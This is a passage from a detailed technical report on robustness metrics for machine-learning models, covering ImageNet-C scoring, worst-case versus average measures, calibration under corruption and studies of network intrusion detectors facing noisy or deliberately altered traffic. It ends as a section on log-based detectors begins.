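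A model can get a low mCE just by being good at everything. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also subtract each model's error on clean images, $E_{\text{clean}}$, before dividing:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\bigl(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\bigl(E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}$$

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the clean error also fell, from 43.5% to 23.9%. The relative score barely improved, and by one reading it got worse. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on damaged photographs mainly because they were more accurate overall. A lower clean error does not always mean a lower mCE, though. VGG-19 had a lower clean error than ResNet-18 (27.6% against 30.2%) but a higher mCE (88.9 against 84.7).

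Like any measure of a drop, the relative score is zero for a bad model that gets no worse on corrupted inputs. Dividing by the reference model's drop also makes the score unstable when a corruption hardly affects that model, because the denominator is then close to zero and a trivial difference in the numerator produces a huge score.

### What later tests changed

No single score had replaced the mCE by 2026. Later benchmarks mostly kept the grid of corruption types and severities but changed the corruptions in it or what testers measure in each cell.

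Fifteen types of corruption may amount to fewer than 15 separate tests. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) says that two corruptions overlap when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. ImageNet-C has three kinds of random noise, and their corruption errors lie within six points of one another for each of the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results. An average that counts them separately gives noise a good deal of influence. Packet loss would have similar influence in a traffic benchmark that included three ways of losing packets and one parsing mistake.

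Koddenbrock and colleagues chose corruptions to suit each application. They gave the language model GPT-4o a description of the application and a fixed list of possible corruptions, asked it ten times which ones were realistic, and kept the majority choice. For example, it picked clouds for satellite pictures and grid distortion for industrial inspection. The choices were consistent and agreed with the researchers' own lists of plausible and implausible corruptions. This is reasonable evidence that the corruptions make sense, but not that they occur in practice as often as the test assumes.

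ImageNet-C also applies essentially one corruption at a time. ISO/IEC's draft requires developers to test meaningful combinations as well. This seems right for a network sensor, because the heavy traffic that makes it lose packets may also delay its records. Testing single corruptions is still useful for finding which error caused a failure.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich's score is an average. They define corruption robustness as the expected share of right verdicts when corruptions $c$ occur about as often as in the real world:

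$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Bigl[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\bigl(f(c(x)) = y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $y$ is the right label. Research on attacks generally uses a worst-case score instead. It counts an input as a success only if no perturbation $\delta$ up to a chosen size $b$ makes the model err:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(b) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\bigl(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le b\bigr)$$

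Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum over $\delta$ outside the probability, which taken literally means that the same change is applied to every input. An attacker can choose a different change for each input, and the version here allows for that. The bars around $\delta$ stand for its size, for example the largest change to any one feature. To measure the size of a change to a flow, testers have to decide how many bytes of padding count as much as one second of delay, and the score depends on that choice.

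The average suits accidents. A failing sensor doesn't look for the detector's weak point, so what matters is how often each error occurs and how much it costs. The worst case suits attacks, because an attacker who finds one disguise that works can use it every time. An invented comparison shows how far apart the answers can be. The figures are detection rates for malicious connections whose records were damaged:

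| Damage | Share of damaged records | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost packets | 60% | 95% | 87% |
| Duplicated record | 25% | 94% | 86% |
| Clock error | 10% | 93% | 86% |
| Record cut short | 5% | 40% | 82% |
| **Average, weighted by frequency** | | **91.8%** | **86.4%** |
| **Lowest rate** | | **40%** | **82%** |

If all the damage is accidental, the company should choose A, which catches about five more attacks per hundred. But an attacker may be able to cut records short, perhaps by overloading the link between sensor and detector. In that case, the 5% in the second column no longer applies, and A catches at most 40% of that attacker's connections. It may catch even fewer, because the attacker can choose a different kind of damage for each connection.

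The table contains a second reversal. With equal weights for the four kinds of damage, as in the mCE, A averages 80.5% and B about 85%. An equal-weight average measures how a detector would perform if every listed error were equally common. This is almost never true for a real sensor, so equal weighting is not a neutral choice for accidental errors.

The two scores can differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network with a defence against adversarial images that other researchers had already found ways around, and it still made the network's predictions noticeably steadier under ordinary perturbations such as bad weather and camera shake. They also note that speech recognition research has concentrated on street noise and background chatter, while in image research "robustness" had often come to mean only robustness to attack.

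Worst-case scores have practical problems. Testers usually estimate them by running attacks, and an attack that fails may only have been a weak one. The measured $R_{\text{worst}}$ is therefore an upper limit, and it tends to fall when somebody invents a better attack. The score can also be too pessimistic for accidents, since it gives a one-in-a-billion error the same importance as a daily one. Averages usually suit accidents better, but if one missed attack could shut down a hospital, its engineers have reason to care about the worst accidental error too. Freiesleben and Grote's definition sets a tolerance for every level of packet loss, so it is also a worst-case requirement for an accidental error.

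### The probability of failure

A measure between the two starts from a single input and a stated distribution $Q$ of errors, and gives the probability that the detector does something other than what the developers specified:

$$p_{\text{fail}}(x) = \mathbb{P}_{\varepsilon \sim Q}\bigl(f(\varepsilon(x)) \text{ departs from the expected behaviour}\bigr)$$

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are spread across many inputs or concentrated in a few. Suppose 1,000 malicious connections are each damaged in 100 different ways, and a detector misses 1% of the damaged versions. Each connection might be missed under one kind of damage, or ten connections could be missed under every kind while the other 990 are always caught. In the second case, the detector will miss those ten attacks whenever their records are damaged in any of these ways, and anyone who discovers one of them can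 repeat it.

Testers can count an input as robust if its probability of failure is below a limit, such as one in a thousand. A limit of zero brings the measure close to the worst case, while a higher limit allows rare errors. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* proposes this kind of compromise for training, on the grounds that training against worst-case changes can be too conservative and greatly reduce a model's performance on ordinary inputs.

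ISO/IEC's draft includes the measure under the name "statistical reliability engineering" and requires the critical probability to be set in advance. The draft states that sampling can find actual counterexamples but gives no guarantee. A more basic weakness is that the measure depends on $Q$. Engineers can use a sensor's logs to estimate how often it loses packets, but they can't use logs to determine the distribution of what an attacker will try next. A failure probability calculated for random damage is very little help in predicting how a system will handle damage chosen by an attacker.

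### The smallest perturbation that changes a verdict

Instead of fixing the size of the perturbation and counting failures, testers can look for the size at which each verdict gives way:

$$r(x) = \min\bigl\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)\bigr\}$$

Suppose five malicious connections stop triggering the detector when an attacker pads them by 3%, 5%, 8%, 20% and 60% respectively. These distances give the worst-case detection rate for any amount of padding, which is 100% below 3%, 40% at 10%, and 0% from 60% upwards. A single worst-case score gives the rate for only one amount, and a detector that detects more attacks than another at that amount may detect fewer at a different one.

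Averaging the distances loses this advantage. Their mean is 19%, which is well above the limit if attackers can add at most 10% padding, but three of the five connections evade detection within that limit. The one connection that withstands 60% raises the mean. Like stability, the measure assumes that the verdict should stay the same.

The smallest sufficient change is hard to find exactly. An attack that succeeds with 8% padding proves only that the minimum is 8% or less. ISO/IEC's draft describes a method that estimates a size below which no change can flip the verdict, based on how steeply the network's output can change near an input. Since this is a statistical estimate and not a proof, the draft recommends it for comparing networks rather than for assessing any one network in absolute terms.

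### Confidence under corruption

Many detectors give a confidence with each verdict, and operators use it to decide which alerts to check first or when to hand a case to a person. A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of its verdicts at 90% confidence are right. To measure this, testers sort verdicts into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

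$$ECE = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\bigr|$$

Here $n_k$ of the $n$ verdicts are in group $k$, $\text{acc}_k$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_k$ is their average confidence. Rehman and Shafique take the absolute difference between the calibration error before and after corruption, $|ECE_{\text{pert}} - ECE_{\text{clean}}|$.

If a detector gives 200 verdicts at 90% confidence and 180 are right, its calibration error is zero. If only 140 are right when records are damaged and the stated confidence stays at 90%, the error is 20 points, and an operator who relies on the confidence will trust too many wrong verdicts. Drift, the absolute difference between the sizes of the clean and damaged errors, can miss a change. It is zero for a detector that is 10 points overconfident on clean records and 10 points underconfident on damaged ones. It is also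 the same whether the error falls from 10 points to 2 or rises from 2 to 10. Reporting both errors with their signs avoids these problems.

Rehman and Shafique combine the drift with three other quantities in what they call the Robustness Corruption Index:

$$RCI = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(D_{\text{acc}} + D_{\text{cal}} + D_{\text{ent}} + D_{\text{fail}}\bigr)$$

$D_{\text{acc}}$ is the relative drop in accuracy and $D_{\text{cal}}$ is the calibration drift. $D_{\text{ent}}$ uses entropy, the usual measure of spread, to measure how much less varied the model's answers have become over the whole test set. $D_{\text{fail}}$ weights newly wrong answers by how serious they are. $D_{\text{ent}}$ is useful for security because it would reveal a detector that labels everything harmless when its inputs are damaged, even if nobody has labelled the traffic. ISO/IEC's draft uses entropy differently. It suggests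 that low entropy in a model's probabilities for each input can indicate robustness, since the model is then confident in its answer. However, a detector that labelled every input harmless with complete certainty would get a perfect score on that measure.

Rehman and Shafique weighted the terms equally because they saw no theoretical basis for any other weights. They report that alternative weightings gave scores correlated with theirs at about 0.95 to 0.99, which is some evidence that the choice of weights has little effect on rankings within their own tests. An operator still can't tell from an index of 0.2 whether the problem is missed attacks or misplaced confidence. For models that give no confidence scores, they average the remaining three terms and treat the result as comparable with the full index. This is doubtful, because if calibration drift is usually smaller than the other terms,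 leaving it out raises the average and makes a model look less robust.

### When damage improves the score

A perturbation can also raise accuracy. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about images, applying 19 types of corruption to the images at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes improved accuracy, an effect that earlier researchers had also noticed and called the visual quality paradox.

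Sui and colleagues looked at how the models spread probability over the possible answers. The gains came partly from wrong answers that changed to right ones that had low probability, while many originally correct answers became less probable or changed. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and blurring the images makes 40 of these answers wrong and corrects 55 others. Accuracy rises from 70% to 71.5%, although 95 answers have changed. A test that measured only the drop in accuracy would give a negative number, and a careless reader might conclude that blur makes the model more reliable.

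It is less clear how often this happens in general. Sui and colleagues selected 849 questions from a pool of 4,000, favouring those whose answers varied under corruption, so their set should exaggerate such changes. They also studied image models, and a traffic detector may behave differently. But the same arithmetic applies to any classifier, which is a good reason to report flips in both directions along with the change in accuracy.

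### Does accuracy measure robustness at all?

Nearly all the scores so far depend on whether verdicts are right. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses how well a model does its task with how much its answers depend on changes that should not matter. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label, like the always-harmless detector. Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results partly support the objection, since most of the progress measured by the mCE was on clean images.

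Carvalho and colleagues propose a score called posterior agreement. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible labels for an original input $x_i$ and its altered version $\tilde{x}_i$. Apart from constants, it has the form

$$PA = \max_{\beta \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} p_\beta(k \mid x_i)\; p_\beta(k \mid \tilde{x}_i)$$

The inner sum is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities. With two labels, a detector that gives "malicious" a probability of 0.9 for the original flow and 0.8 for the altered one has an overlap of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the probability for the altered flow is 0.1 instead, the overlap is 0.18.

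The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the model's internal scores turn into probabilities. At zero, all labels are equally likely, and at high values nearly all the probability goes to the top label. If no verdict changes, a high $\beta$ brings every overlap close to 1 and the score approaches its maximum of zero. If some verdicts flip, a high $\beta$ makes the overlap for those inputs almost zero, which lowers the score heavily, so the best $\beta$ is lower. The score therefore depends on how decisively the verdicts flipped as well as how many did. It can be computed without knowing the correct labels, and Carvalho and colleagues report that it distinguished between models more clearly than accuracy did, both under attack and on data from new sources.

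All the experiments used images. The method also assumes a finite set of possible answers and treats them as equally likely at the start, which fits poorly with traffic in which perhaps one connection in a hundred is malicious. The score can stay level or rise slightly while accuracy falls. The detector that labels everything harmless gets the maximum score, as it did for stability.

Carvalho and colleagues can accept that last result because they treat robustness as separate from performance. ISO/IEC's definition does not separate the two, so the dispute is partly about what "robustness" means. In practice, posterior agreement is most useful as a refinement of the flip rate for detectors that have already shown an adequate detection rate on clean data.

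### The software that produces the scores

Testers rarely program all this themselves. They use free software packages with ready-made attacks and perturbations, and the age of a package can affect the score. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 such packages on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. They began with 11 well-known packages and found 17 more among 334 candidates. On 21 January 2026, five were active, meaning that the main version of their code had changed in the previous 180 days, 22 were inactive, and the owners had archived one.

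Popularity was a poor guide to whether a package was still active. CleverHans, one of the oldest of the 28 packages, had the most GitHub stars (more than 6,400) but was inactive. The five active packages included the large Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and SecML-Malware, which is particularly relevant to security. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive package may still work well, as finished software needs few changes. They also estimate how long projects stay active, but the paper gives two different medians (about 41 and 35 months), so the simple counts are more reliable.

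Evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a trained model, made up 89% of the attacks the packages supported. Most packages covered only deliberate manipulation. They offer many ways to compute a worst-case score for an image classifier, but a team that wants to know what happens when a sensor drops 3% of its packets will probably have to write the test itself.

An old package can make a model look more robust than it is. If the package's newest attack dates from 2022, a model that withstands every attack in it may still be vulnerable to one published later. Owotogbe and colleagues advise anyone who uses such results as evidence of safety to record the exact version of the package, its settings and the date of the test.

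## How well do network intrusion detectors withstand corrupted traffic data?

A network intrusion detector bases its score and verdict on features that other programs compute. A sensor copies the packets, then a flow program groups those with the same addresses, ports and protocol into flows and computes features for each flow. CICFlowMeter, the flow program used to create several datasets in this field, produces around 80 features. Many are computed separately for the forward direction (from the machine that opened the connection) and the backward direction (the replies).

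Errors early on this path spread to many features. Suppose a machine sends ten packets of 1,000 bytes each, one per second:

| What happens | Packets | Bytes | Duration | Longest gap | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 10 | 10,000 | 9 s | 1 s | 1,111 |
| The sensor loses one packet from the middle | 9 | 9,000 | 9 s | 2 s | 1,000 |
| The sensor samples every second packet | 5 | 5,000 | 8 s | 2 s | 625 |
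| The flow program closes the flow halfway | 5 | 5,000 | 4 s | 1 s | 1,250 |
| The last packet's timestamp is 100 s late | 10 | 10,000 | 109 s | 101 s | 92 |

One lost packet changes four of the five features at once. Sampling does more damage and can make a very short connection disappear.

Other errors arise after the traffic is counted. If the byte count is missing, the software can't compute the byte rate or the average packet size either. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* that the distributed file of one widely used dataset repeats its header line 25 times among the data. A program that doesn't account for the repeats treats every number in the file as text. A fault in the flow program itself is harder to notice, because it distorts the training and test data in the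 same way and the detector may score well on both.

### The usual test

Most experiments alter the extracted flow features rather than the packets. Testers train the detector on clean flows and then, as in the packet-loss example, run it with the same model and alarm threshold on increasingly damaged copies of the test flows. They compare the detection and false-alarm rates at each level of damage with those on the undamaged test flows.

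Bouke and colleagues ran a test of this kind with random noise. Their detector used 7 to 12 features, most of which measure how varied the packet sizes, timing and directions are within a flow. The model was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. To each feature $x_j$ they added noise in proportion to $\sigma_j$, that feature's standard deviation in the training data:

$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j + \eta_j, \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \varepsilon^2\sigma_j^2), \qquad \varepsilon \in \{0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.25\}$$

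If a feature had a standard deviation of 20 units, noise at the 5% level would typically move it by about one unit. They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Measure | Clean | 5% noise | 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Detection rate | 97.7% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.978 | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.813 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Detection rate | 98.6% | 52.1% | 44.3% | 36.0% |
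| | Weighted F1 | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.826 | 0.786 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Detection rate | 38.2% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 31.2% |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.719 | 0.636 | 0.620 | 0.597 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Detection rate | 98.9% | 86.6% | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| | Weighted F1 | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.943 |

On CIC-IDS2017, the smallest noise level made the detector miss nearly half the attacks, yet the weighted F1 score fell only from 0.965 to 0.855. F1 combines precision and detection rate for one class, and the weighted version averages the scores of the two classes in proportion to their size. About 80% of these flows are harmless, so the weighted score can stay high even when the detector misses many attacks. For example, a detector that misses 96 of 200 malicious flows and raises 40 false alarms on 800 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.60 for the malicious class and 0.92 for the harmless class. Its weighted score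 is 0.855, the same as in the table.

The detection rate can also mislead. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it rises from 23.4% to 31.2% as the noise gets stronger, while the AUC falls from 0.517 to 0.497. The AUC is the probability that a random malicious flow gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The extra detections therefore probably occur because the detector raises more alarms overall, including false ones.

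Bouke and colleagues ran the noise test only on detectors that used the small feature set, not on those they trained on the conventional features, which did better on clean data. They attribute the collapse on CIC-IDS2017 to features that depend on fine differences, so it may be limited to features of that kind.

### Nine models under four kinds of noise

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built BERTector, a detector that adapts the language model BERT to read each flow record as a line of text. They applied Poisson, uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise to test records from NSL-KDD and compared BERTector with eight other models. BERTector had the highest accuracy under all four types of noise, with 93.7% under Poisson noise and between 73.4% and 76.8% under the others. The researchers conclude that it is highly robust.

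The results for Gaussian noise are less flattering when false alarms are included. Hu and colleagues do not list false-alarm rates, but these follow from their accuracy, precision and detection figures:

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise | Detection rate, noise | False-alarm rate, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTector | 99.3% | 73.4% | 87.3% | about 43% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 65.5% | 57.2% | about 25% |
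| Gradient boosting | 89.1% | 64.7% | 46.9% | about 14% |
| Deep neural network | 99.1% | 53.9% | 71.4% | about 67% |

Noise raises BERTector's false-alarm rate from about 1.4% to 43%, which is too high for any security team to work with, though it still separates the classes better than the other three detectors. The neural network performs worse. Its accuracy only matches that of a program that flags every record, since about 54% of the test records are malicious.

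Hu and colleagues do not say how strong the noise was, so it is impossible to compare their results with those of Bouke and colleagues on the same dataset, or to say why Poisson noise did the least harm. Their measurements of text length suggest a possible reason. With BERT's standard method of splitting text, the longest clean record had 123 pieces, compared with 129 under Poisson noise and about 485 under the other three types. Poisson noise consists of whole numbers, while the others probably turned a count such as 3 into a long decimal such as 3.0417. Sensors count packets in whole numbers, so part of the loss may come from a number format that the detector would never encounter in use.

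They present the noise as a simulation of an attacker's interference, but random changes are a weak substitute for chosen ones.

### Changes chosen to mislead

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), tests three models on traffic data changed deliberately to mislead them. The dataset, ACI-IoT-2023, has 1.23 million flows from a network of connected devices, sorted into 12 classes. The models are a random forest (many decision trees that vote), an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences) and a network that they call a CNN, although its six layers are fully connected. They computed misleading changes for each neural network. Such changes can't be computed directly for a random forest, so they tested it on the ones made for the CNN.

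| Size of change (standard deviations) | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| 0.01, weaker attack | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 0.01, stronger attack | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| 0.1, weaker attack | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| 0.1, stronger attack | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The figures are accuracies over all 12 classes. Harmless flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so labelling every flow harmless would have scored about as well as the forest. Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse in the forest's accuracy to its decision trees, which compare one feature at a time with a fixed threshold that a tiny change can make a flow cross. They recommend the CNN for real use.

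Their choice of features gives another possible reason. The 30 inputs include the flow's identifier, ports and timestamp, all converted to numbers. If the attacks in the dataset ran at different times, a forest can reach 99.98% largely by learning when each attack ran. A small shift in the timestamp then moves a flow into another attack's time period, which would make the forest fragile regardless of its structure.

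Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, compared fifteen models on NF-UQ-NIDS, a merged collection of network traffic. Eight attack algorithms altered flows to target one neural network, and the other fourteen models were tested on the same altered flows. The average detection rate fell from 87% to 67%. The 67% includes both altered and untouched attacks, so the drop on altered attacks alone was larger. The random forest fell from 97% to 65%, while LightGBM fell only from 98% to 87%. Two simple statistical models had the smallest drops, but they had detected only 43% and 54% of attacks before the flows were altered.

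Alatawi also trained a defence on altered flows, which reduced the average share of altered flows that passed as normal from 41% to 3%. The training and test flows were altered by the same eight algorithms, so this result is little evidence of how well the defence would work against other algorithms.

### Flows that no packets could produce

Adding noise to finished features can create a record that no real connection could have left behind. Many features are linked by arithmetic, for example

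$$\text{byte rate} = \frac{\text{total bytes}}{\text{duration}}$$

The stolen customer files from earlier were sent in 40 seconds and 1,500 packets. If they totaled 1,800,000 bytes, the byte rate was 45,000 bytes per second. Noise added separately to the duration, total and rate might change them to 44 seconds, 1,710,000 bytes and 47,000 bytes per second. But 1,710,000 bytes in 44 seconds is about 38,864 bytes per second, so no set of packets would have led the flow program to write these three numbers in one record.

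A simple check that recomputes the rate would catch the altered flow before it reached the model, so a missed detection may not correspond to any real danger. The model may also respond strangely to impossible combinations of values, which could raise or lower the score.

Testers can repair such a record by keeping the altered duration and byte count and recomputing everything that depends on them, so the rate becomes 38,864 and the average packet size 1,140 bytes. But they have to decide which features to keep, because keeping the altered rate and duration instead would give a total of 2,068,000 bytes, which is a different flow.

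Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured how common the problem is by checking eight such identities, all of which held for every clean test flow. After the alterations, between 74% and 93% of flows broke a given identity, on average across the eight. Even with the smallest alterations, the figure was 74% to 81%. These violations occurred even though Zaro had kept values within the range of the training data, rounded counts to whole numbers and put each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order.

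Zaro then repeated most of the attacks and recomputed all eight identities after every step. The lowest detection rates changed little. The two tree-based models stayed at 99.8%, while one neural network went from 90.9% to 94.3% and the other from 94.6% to 93.2%. The broken identities had therefore not distorted the results much for the four models in this study. This doesn't show that the same is true of experiments that alter other features or never check the identities.

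Repairing an altered record so that every equation holds doesn't guarantee that a matching set of packets exists. For example, if all packets are between 100 and 1,500 bytes long, the standard deviation of their lengths can't be much above 700 bytes, but a repaired record can still violate limits like this. Raj and colleagues concede that their altered flows would correspond to broken packets.

The same problem affects claims about accidental errors. Bouke and colleagues describe their noise as simulating sensor degradation, but a sensor that loses packets can only lower the counts, while Gaussian noise raises them as often as it lowers them. The flow program also computes its features from whatever packets are left, so a flow with missing packets still satisfies every identity between those features. None of the experiments in this section deletes packets from a recording. A tester with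 the original recording could delete packets, both singly and in bursts, and run the flow program again. The noise results are weak evidence about what such a test would find.

### Altered attacks and unfamiliar attacks

Researchers sometimes alter known attacks and use them as substitutes for zero-day attacks, which nobody has recorded before. Zaro had planned to do the same and had added a check with genuinely unfamiliar attacks. The substitutes failed the check, and that failure became the main subject of the study.

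The data are a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, with 1,715,197 flows after cleaning. The attacks fall into six families: denial of service from one source (DoS) and from many (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and web attacks. Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost (another method that combines decision trees), a small convolutional network and an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables of numbers. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows and ran every experiment five times with different random samples.

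In the first test, an imagined attacker alters flows from known families. The attacker can change only the 42 of 82 features that depend at least partly on what the attacker's machine sends, and each change has a size limit. The main limit, 0.2 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, lets the attacker roughly double or halve a typical feature. In the second test, Zaro removed one family from the training data, retrained the detectors, and measured how many of that family's flows they caught.

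| Model | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, strongest alteration | Withheld families, average | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

The models differed more under larger alterations. At a limit of 0.5, which allows a typical feature to grow fivefold, the convolutional network detected 18.7% of the altered attacks and the FT-Transformer 66.7%, while both tree-based models stayed above 99%. When changes of the same size were random rather than chosen, the convolutional network detected 96.7% of the attacks, so testing it with noise alone would have suggested it was robust.

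The random forest here was robust, unlike the one that Raj and colleagues tested. An exact search on a sample of flows confirmed that almost none of the permitted changes would fool it. Zaro had removed identifiers, ports and timestamps, and the attacker could not change the server's replies. Zaro suggests, but did not verify, that the trees may rely on those replies. Alatawi's forest fell between the other two, and together the three results suggest that random forests are neither fragile nor robust in general. The available features, and which of them the attacker can change, seem to matter at least as much as the type of model.

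Detection rates varied widely among the withheld families, which the averages do not show. Every model caught all the DDoS flows without having trained on any, plausibly because they resemble the DoS flows that remained in the training data. The forest detected 48% of port scans and 57% of password guessing, while the other models detected at most 10% and 4% respectively. Chance also affected the results, since the FT-Transformer detected 88% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Each test contained only 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks, so Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families.

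Could the gap be an artefact of the method? Zaro tried several alternatives:

- Averaging the altered attacks by family, as for the withheld ones, gives gaps of 23 to 66 points. Weighting the withheld families by their number of flows gives 15 to 57.
- Two detectors that learned only from harmless traffic, and flag whatever looks unusual, caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks at the same threshold.
- Retraining the tree-based models to recognise each family, and to flag flows that they were unsure were harmless, gave 67.0% for the forest and 52.7% for XGBoost.
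- Training on earlier flows and testing on later ones left gaps of 29 to 62 points for the three models tested.
- On a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the gaps for those three models were 17, 28 and 68 points.

These results are good evidence that, on these datasets, a detector's score on altered versions of known attacks greatly overstates its ability to catch new kinds of attack. This is not very surprising, since an altered flow stays close to the original, while a new kind of attack may not resemble any known one. The more useful findings are the size of the gap and the fact that robustness didn't predict which detector would catch more new attacks. XGBoost was as robust as the forest but caught about half as many unfamiliar attacks.

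A security team needs robustness scores as well as detection rates for withheld attack families. The scores measure how a detector responds to incorrect inputs, such as altered flows, while the detection rates measure how well it generalises. The study's results don't cover accidental damage, because lost packets would change the replies too. The study also tried no defences, and a family withheld from a test network is only a substitute for an attack that has not been invented yet. Zaro used an AI research assistant to write and run the experiment code, and has published the code and the results of each run for others to check.

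The alarm threshold also matters. Bouke and colleagues trained on the first four days of CIC-IDS2017 and tested on Friday's traffic, which included new DDoS attacks and port scans. Their LightGBM model caught only 18% of the DDoS flows, while all of Zaro's models caught 100%, but its false-alarm rate was 0.03%, about a thirtieth of what Zaro allowed. Its AUC was 0.86, so it ranked most attacks above most harmless flows but scored them too low to trigger an alarm. The two studies also prepared their data differently, so the threshold may only partly explain the gap.

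### Flaws in the datasets

All these results depend on a few public datasets in which researchers have found serious faults. Real traffic contains private information and is hard to label, so most of the datasets come from test networks where researchers staged both the attacks and the ordinary use.

Flood (2025) examines such datasets in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, and calls warning signs of poor design, such as highly repetitive data, "bad data design smells". The thesis reviews more than 40 papers from leading conferences and reports that artefacts in the data can reduce a model's classification accuracy by over 90%. Flood also measured the datasets' complexity and found them very simple, even compared with simple benchmarks in other fields. Near-perfect scores on clean data are therefore weak evidence of a good detector.

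Some artefacts let a detector recognise attacks from a single feature. In UNSW-NB15, according to Bouke and colleagues, the time-to-live value of the sender's packets separates attacks from harmless traffic almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989. This value is a counter that starts at a number set by the sending machine and drops by one at each router. It indicates which machines in the test network sent the packets, and an attacker elsewhere may have a different value. In CIC-IDS2017, an earlier audit found that some types of attack could be recognised by one feature alone, such as a duration of exactly zero.

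Artefacts like these can raise or lower a robustness score. If one feature separates attacks widely from harmless flows, moderate noise will not close the gap, and the detector looks robust. This may partly explain why the noise test caused the smallest losses on UNSW-NB15, where one feature was computed from time-to-live values. If the detector relies on an exact value such as zero, even the slightest noise removes the clue, and the detector looks more fragile than one that has learned what the attack does. A tester can check for either effect by removing the suspicious feature, retraining the detector and repeating the noise test.

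Wrong labels and wrongly assembled flows also make these tests less reliable. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, none of the seven models that Bouke and colleagues compared detected more than 44% of attacks, even on clean data. On the corrected release, Zaro's detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. The two studies used different samples and mixtures of attacks, so the corrections may not account for all of the difference. Still, a fall in detection from 38% to 23% under noise means little if the clean figure depends so heavily on which release the researchers used.

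Duplicates are another problem, because a detector can score well by memorizing flows that appear in both the training and the test data. Zaro removed about 385,000 exact copies from CIC-IDS2017, 18% of the flows that remained after the first cleaning step. Even without exact copies, a random split puts nearly identical flows from one attack in both sets. When Zaro split the data by time instead, the convolutional network's detection rate on altered data fell from 90.9% to 80.3%.

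Routine cleaning also removes some of the errors that a robustness test should include, since a detector in use can't skip a connection whose record is incomplete. Flow software can give an infinite byte rate when it divides by a duration close to zero. Raj and colleagues deleted flows with infinite values, and Zaro deleted flows with infinite or missing values. Bouke and colleagues filled the gaps with the median from the training data.

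## How well do detectors that read system logs cope with altered or wrongly parsed records?

Log detectors work from text that programmers wrote for people to read, unlike network detectors, which work from numbers. A program writes a line to its log, such as `Password accepted for maria`, when something happens that its developers thought worth recording. For most detectors, a log parser first replaces the values that vary with a placeholder, which leaves the template `Password accepted for *`.

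*Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) describes the usual next steps. Software groups the templates into sequences, by session or by a fixed number of lines or minutes, and turns each sequence into numbers as input to a model. Some models, such as DeepLog, learn only from normal sequences. They predict the next template and raise an alarm if a different one appears. Others are classifiers that learn from labelled normal and abnormal sequences.

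An abnormal sequence of log records can come from a failing disk or from an intruder. The public log collections that researchers use most come from large computer systems and mainly record faults. HDFS, for example, holds 11 million lines from a file system spread over more than 200 machines, and BGL holds 4.7 million lines from a supercomputer. Most of the results below therefore concern fault detection and are only indirect evidence about attack detection.

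### A reworded line

Suppose a login server writes four lines in every normal session, and a software update rewords the second:

| Before the update | Template | After the update | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
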